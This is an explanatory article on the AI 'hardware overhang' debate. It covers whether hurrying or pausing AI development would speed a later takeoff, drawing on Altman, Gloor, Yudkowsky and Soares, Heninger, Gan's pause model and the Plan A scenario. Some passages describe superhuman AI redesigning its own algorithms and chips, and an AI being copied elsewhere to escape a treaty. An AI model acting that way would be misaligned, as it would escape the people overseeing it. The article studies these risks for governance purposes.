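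McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers both policies. Sandberg feared that the overhang would cause a sudden explosion, but McAleese fears that cheap hardware would let too many groups build superintelligence, including ones that can't afford a safety team. Large laboratories could prevent this by investing heavily in hardware so that one of them builds superintelligence first, but that might also make it arrive sooner. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each further year of safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. On those figures, building superintelligence five years earlier adds about five points of risk, so the investment is worthwhile only if keeping small groups from building it first reduces the risk by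 more than that.

Slowing hardware progress would also keep the number of builders small, without reducing the time available for safety research. McAleese thinks it would be difficult in practice, because chip makers have strong incentives to keep improving their products. It might be more feasible for cloud companies to refuse large amounts of computing power to customers they don't trust. Slower chips and faster AI are also compatible as policies, because leading laboratories could buy hardware early while chips improve more slowly.

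### Hurrying AI to use up the slack

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang to argue that powerful AI should arrive soon. He wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was such short timelines and a slow takeoff, which would give people time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe. Short timelines would make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang", and Altman thought they might also make coordination easier. OpenAI still expected that developers would need to slow down at critical moments and might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

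Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, points out that hurrying can slow the takeoff only if powerful AI arrives after the leading developer has reached the most it is willing to spend. Until then, the compute used in the largest training runs grows both because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more computation. Gloor calls this period the "ramp-up" phase. Once spending reaches its ceiling, compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper. If powerful AI arrives during the ramp-up, developers can still spend much more, so hurrying mostly just makes it arrive sooner.

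Suppose the ceiling on spending is $100 billion and the price of compute halves every two years. A developer that reaches human-level AI with a $100 million system could in principle get a thousand times as much compute by raising more money. It couldn't buy that many new chips overnight, but it could rent existing ones or outbid their current users. A developer that reaches human-level AI when it is already spending $100 billion would have to wait about 20 years for cheaper chips to provide the same increase. The earlier AI would have more room to scale up, even though it ran on worse chips.

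If the condition holds, hurrying AI development makes sense. Developers would raise their spending to its limit while chips were still too weak for powerful AI, so the years of fastest compute growth would pass without much danger. When powerful AI arrived, compute would be growing only as fast as chips improved.

In 2023, Gloor saw no good reason to be confident that AI would take that long. Someone could still gamble on hurrying, accepting a worse result if AI came soon in return for a better one if it came late. Gloor objects that we can't recover from slowing down too late, whereas slowing down too early may do little harm, because if powerful AI is more than a decade away, developers who evade the limits can't yet build anything catastrophic with their extra compute.

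Gloor also discusses a thought experiment that favours Altman, in which someone spends billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years earlier. AI would now be more advanced, but safety researchers would have had a useful model to study for much longer, and the world might be better off. Gloor grants that this argument has some merit. But GPT-3 was harmless, and researchers learned an unusual amount from it about the kind of AI that was coming. Nobody could promise that the models built during the rest of the ramp-up would be as harmless or as informative.

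### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the case for hurrying in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement. They don't think progress would stay gradual even if the smartest AI took up most of the world's computing power, because intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans developed from chimpanzee-like ancestors step by step, but too quickly for other animals to adapt. Likewise, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter and faster AIs. There is a lot of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

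This answers Altman directly. An AI that arrives with no spare hardware can create an overhang by reducing the computing power it needs to run. But developing AI sooner might still gain some time, because one AI that needs all the world's computers can do less research than a thousand copies could, so improvements should come more slowly at first. How much time depends on how much research effort improves software, which nobody has measured well.

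Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that if building an AI takes more computing power than running it, the training hardware can run many copies once training ends. This is the strongest objection to building AI sooner to avoid an overhang, at least for language models. The size of this surplus of hardware depends on how much data the developer used and how long training took, not on how long Moore's law has continued, so building AI sooner would not remove it.

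Their next objection, about safety, would apply even if hurrying did slow the takeoff. Developers grow modern AIs through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody is close to knowing how to make one reliably care about what its designers want. Building more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve that problem. Soares has argued that some of the necessary work has to happen in sequence, so more researchers can't make up for lost years. If hurrying brought powerful AI five years closer and made the takeoff one year longer, safety researchers would lose four years overall. They could benefit only if the extra year with powerful AI taught them more than five years without it. OpenAI's experience with its most capable models is some evidence that later years are more useful, but not that they are five times as useful.

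Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares accuse Altman of using the overhang as an excuse, since he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. His motives have no bearing on whether the argument was right. But the building shows that spending in 2023 was still well below its ceiling, so an AI that arrived then would have had plenty of room to grow. It also adds to the stock of chips that a later breakthrough could use. Altman could give Christiano's answer, that the new chips will already be running AI almost as good as the breakthrough. But that answer depends on AI improving in small steps, and if it does, there was little reason to fear an overhang or to hurry AI to avoid one.

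## Would pausing AI while chips accumulate make the later takeoff worse?

Suppose governments ban all progress in AI for five years and then lift the ban. Chips keep improving in the meantime, so developers can now train on far more computing power than anyone had when the ban began. AI might make up the five years of missed progress in a few months, which would leave safety researchers little time with each new generation of models. Some people conclude that it would be better not to pause, and to let AI use the chips as they arrive.

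The worry about a pause overhang is stronger than the original argument in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a missing insight. Developers already know how to turn more chips into better AI, and only the ban stops them.

### Catching up or starting again

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extreme cases for what happens after a pause. In one, developers immediately catch up to where they would have been without it. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is between these extremes but doesn't know where.

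The effect of a pause depends largely on whether a developer can skip steps afterward. A model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 used would have been worse than GPT-4, and the larger that gap, the less a stock of chips can make up for lost research. Developers also learn from each training run how to do a larger one. And a pause cuts off revenue, investment, recruits, data from users and help from better AI tools, all of which speed up progress. Stein-Perlman therefore thinks catching up fully after a pause is even less realistic than it first seems.

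Building the computers takes time too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the product. Companies that stopped building data centres during a pause couldn't quickly do a training run a hundred times larger afterwards. But if they kept building data centres to serve customers, the computers would be ready when the pause ended.

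How a pause ends also matters. A limit on training compute could end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman suggests raising the limit gradually or replacing it with safety audits.

### Has this happened to other technologies?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and found no good ones. Heninger examined several hundred graphs from a 135-entry database and 21 of AI Impacts' own case studies. A precedent had to show a steady trend, a pause caused by an outside event such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the trend, driven by better inputs.

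The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very fast progress followed. Even then the record didn't quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again.

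Optical cables fit the pattern better, but their progress paused because the next generation needed three design changes at once. Progress in particle accelerators also sped up when physicists found new designs. Both cases look more like the late breakthrough in the original overhang argument than like a ban.

The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933. Heninger found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, the best other candidate for an overhang was the US navy between the world wars, but the other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

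Heninger suggests several reasons why such rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and a year later strict guidelines replaced the halt. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. AI developers are major buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow chip development too.

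This is only moderate evidence about AI. Few inputs improve as fast as AI chips, and pursuing the land speed record was a hobby in which even the most expensive projects cost tens of millions of dollars. AI companies would have far more money to use accumulated chips. A treaty can also collapse suddenly, whereas governments usually repeal laws slowly. Heninger still considers an overhang plausible, but thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ended at all.

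### Does the rebound outweigh the delay?

A pause delays dangerous AI, and the overhang is a side effect of that delay. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, argues that opponents of a pause must therefore show that the side effect outweighs the benefit. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause clearly delays it.

The case against pausing assumes that most progress on safety must come from studying nearly superhuman models, and that the rebound after a pause would be so fast that researchers would get less time with those models than they would have had without one. The essay grants the first assumption for the sake of argument but disputes the second. If the takeoff would have lasted a couple of years without a pause, the rebound would have to take months, or a year at most, for researchers to lose much time. The essay considers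 this unlikely because a pause would reduce investment in chips, factories, research and tools, and much of the missing work would have to be done in sequence.

One commenter expected a far bigger jump. They estimated that after a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and developers would spend eight times as much. Together, these would make the next training run about 32,000 times larger in effect. The hardware figure assumes that chips become four times better every year. If the price of compute halves every two years instead, the same money buys 2.8 times as much after three years, and the total falls to about 1,400, which is still a huge jump. Most of this growth would also have happened without a pause, but spread over the three years.

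The essay's author replied that the estimate ignores how much these investments depend on demand from AI developers. But other commenters pointed out companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. If a pause covered only the largest training runs, research on algorithms would continue too, and one commenter thought that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, because a limit on the largest runs is probably the easiest kind to agree on.

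### A pause in numbers

The economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* can be used to calculate a rebound after a pause. In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, but research capacity doubles only every 12 months because of diminishing returns. The takeoff from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in practically all intellectual work takes 18 months at full speed. Gan takes that figure from an example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group.

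Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff, at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*)(*xK*)^*ε*.

Here *K* is the stock of compute, *x* is the share devoted to research, and *ε* is 1/2. The function *φ* measures how much AI of a given capability helps with research. Since the AI has to pass through the same levels of capability with or without a pause, the total research capacity needed is the same in both cases. A pause of *P* months at the start multiplies the capacity available on restarting by 2^(*P*/12), so the length of the takeoff afterwards, *T* months, satisfies

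2^(*P*/12) × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 2^1.5 − 1.

For a 24-month pause, 2^(*T*/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1)/4, or about 1.457, so *T* is about 6.5 months. Gan gives the same figure for how long a secret project would need to complete the takeoff if it began 24 months into a pause. The table applies the formula to pauses of other lengths. These figures are calculations from the model, not forecasts.

| Length of pause | Length of takeoff afterwards | Months from start of pause to end of takeoff | Delay compared with no pause |
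|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 39.6 | 21.6 months |

The two-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by just over a year, but the dangerous period is about a third as long as it would be without a pause. This outcome lies between Stein-Perlman's extremes. If developers caught up fully, the takeoff would end as soon as the pause did, at month 24. If they resumed at the old rate, it would end at month 42.

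The result depends heavily on how fast chips accumulate during the pause. Gan's growth rate matches OpenAI's recent growth of about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, but a pause would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips so quickly. If compute only doubled each year during the two-year pause and then returned to its old growth rate, the takeoff would last 11.2 months instead of 6.5.

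Despite the rebound, pausing looks much safer in Gan's model. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if two rival countries race, and 7% if both pause for two years and continue safety research. Both figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from the other. Without it, the pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 79%.

But the model can't settle the argument about overhangs, because it leaves out the added danger of a fast takeoff. As Gan explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), some of the risk in the model depends on how far AI advances, regardless of speed, and the rest builds up month by month, so a shorter takeoff adds no risk and even removes some. The main calibration also assumes that safety research is equally productive with weak and strong AI, whereas opponents of a pause think researchers learn much more from strong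 models.

Gan also shows that a regulator could prevent the rebound by limiting how much of its compute a developer uses for the takeoff. A developer that starts a year late can repeat the original 18-month takeoff with one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. The accumulated chips do no harm as long as everyone obeys the limit.

### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

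Cheating becomes more tempting as chips accumulate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates how long a country six months behind the leader would need to catch up in secret after both have paused AI development. If it starts when the pause begins, it needs 12 months rather than six, because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to detect a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

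Countries can pay for better monitoring, but in Gan's main example, after about 19 months it costs more than they would gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. These dates depend on invented values for what each country has at stake, whereas the shrinking response time depends only on compute continuing to grow. The response time is also shorter from the start when rivals are closer. A country six months behind but with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

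The rebound and the temptation to cheat both grow with the length of a pause, which favours a short one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a similar recommendation for other reasons. Considering only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to develop general AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can test the actual system, and during a longer delay more people would die whom advanced AI might have saved. But he warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

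A late pause still creates an overhang. In Gan's model, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway through the range of capability, and only three more to finish. Pausing for a year at the halfway point would cut those three months to about one and a half. The pause makes sense only if a year of safety research on nearly finished AI is worth more than the lost month and a half, which seems likely if the pause holds.

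### Plan A and its dry tinder

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. From about 2030 the deal holds back new algorithms while the stock of chips grows, so AI improves mainly through more compute. In 2035 the two countries pause development at the level of top human experts, and in 2040 they resume. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, add that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to make AI safe.

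Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable wood. The plan's supplement has compute growing about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033. Over three years, this multiplies compute by about 126, which Forethought rounds to 100. Growth then slows to between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Forethought uses the middle of that range and one more year of fast growth to get another factor of about 100. The full range gives a factor of 20 to about 300.

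The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the plan, so one that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over in less than a day. Gan assumes that compute has a weaker effect on research, which would make the explosion 10 times faster in 2033 (about five weeks instead of a year) and 100 times faster in 2040 (about four days).

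The most extreme of these figures is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that experiments are slow, so finishing a year of research in a day would mean avoiding almost every wait for results at the first attempt. But even an explosion lasting five weeks would leave governments very little time to act.

Unused algorithms could also accumulate during a pause and make a later takeoff faster. Under the plan, companies can study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could immediately adopt the banned ones. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to move first if it suspected the others of planning to.

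Whether this makes the plan worse than doing nothing depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster hardly matters. If the risk is only 10% because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, the extra chips could be disastrous. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan overall.

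The plan treats growing compute as worth the danger. Inspectors can find and guard data centres, whereas algorithms can leak to secret projects. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text instead of in internal signals that people can't follow. And countries can arrange in advance to destroy the new chips if the deal fails. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded permission from the other to keep running. If the deal failed, both countries would fall back on a smaller reserve of chips, in proportion to what they had before the deal.

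This arrangement has to work quickly and under great pressure. The proposal estimates about a 50% chance that a deal like this breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If detecting a violation took several days, the explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its AI elsewhere. Forethought worries most that the other country wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy the chips. It would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Fear of retaliation, which discourages attacks in nuclear deterrence, could here discourage a country from enforcing the deal.

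### Freezing the chips instead

Forethought suggests the opposite approach: ban new chip factories and data centres, and let software improve slowly. If the deal then failed, there would be no huge stock of new chips to speed up the race. The argument for letting hardware grow instead is that better software leaks more easily, and developers with less compute might have to rely on AI whose reasoning nobody can read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but would start with the hardware ban because it is easier to reverse. Countries can build data centres later, but they will be reluctant to destroy ones they already have.

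A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute to slow algorithmic progress without banning it. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach would work best if better algorithms require more compute for experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress is proportional to the growth of compute, so freezing the number of chips would nearly halt it. But if software can improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips, a freeze wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. Inspectors would still have to watch for new algorithms, which are much easier to hide than data centres.
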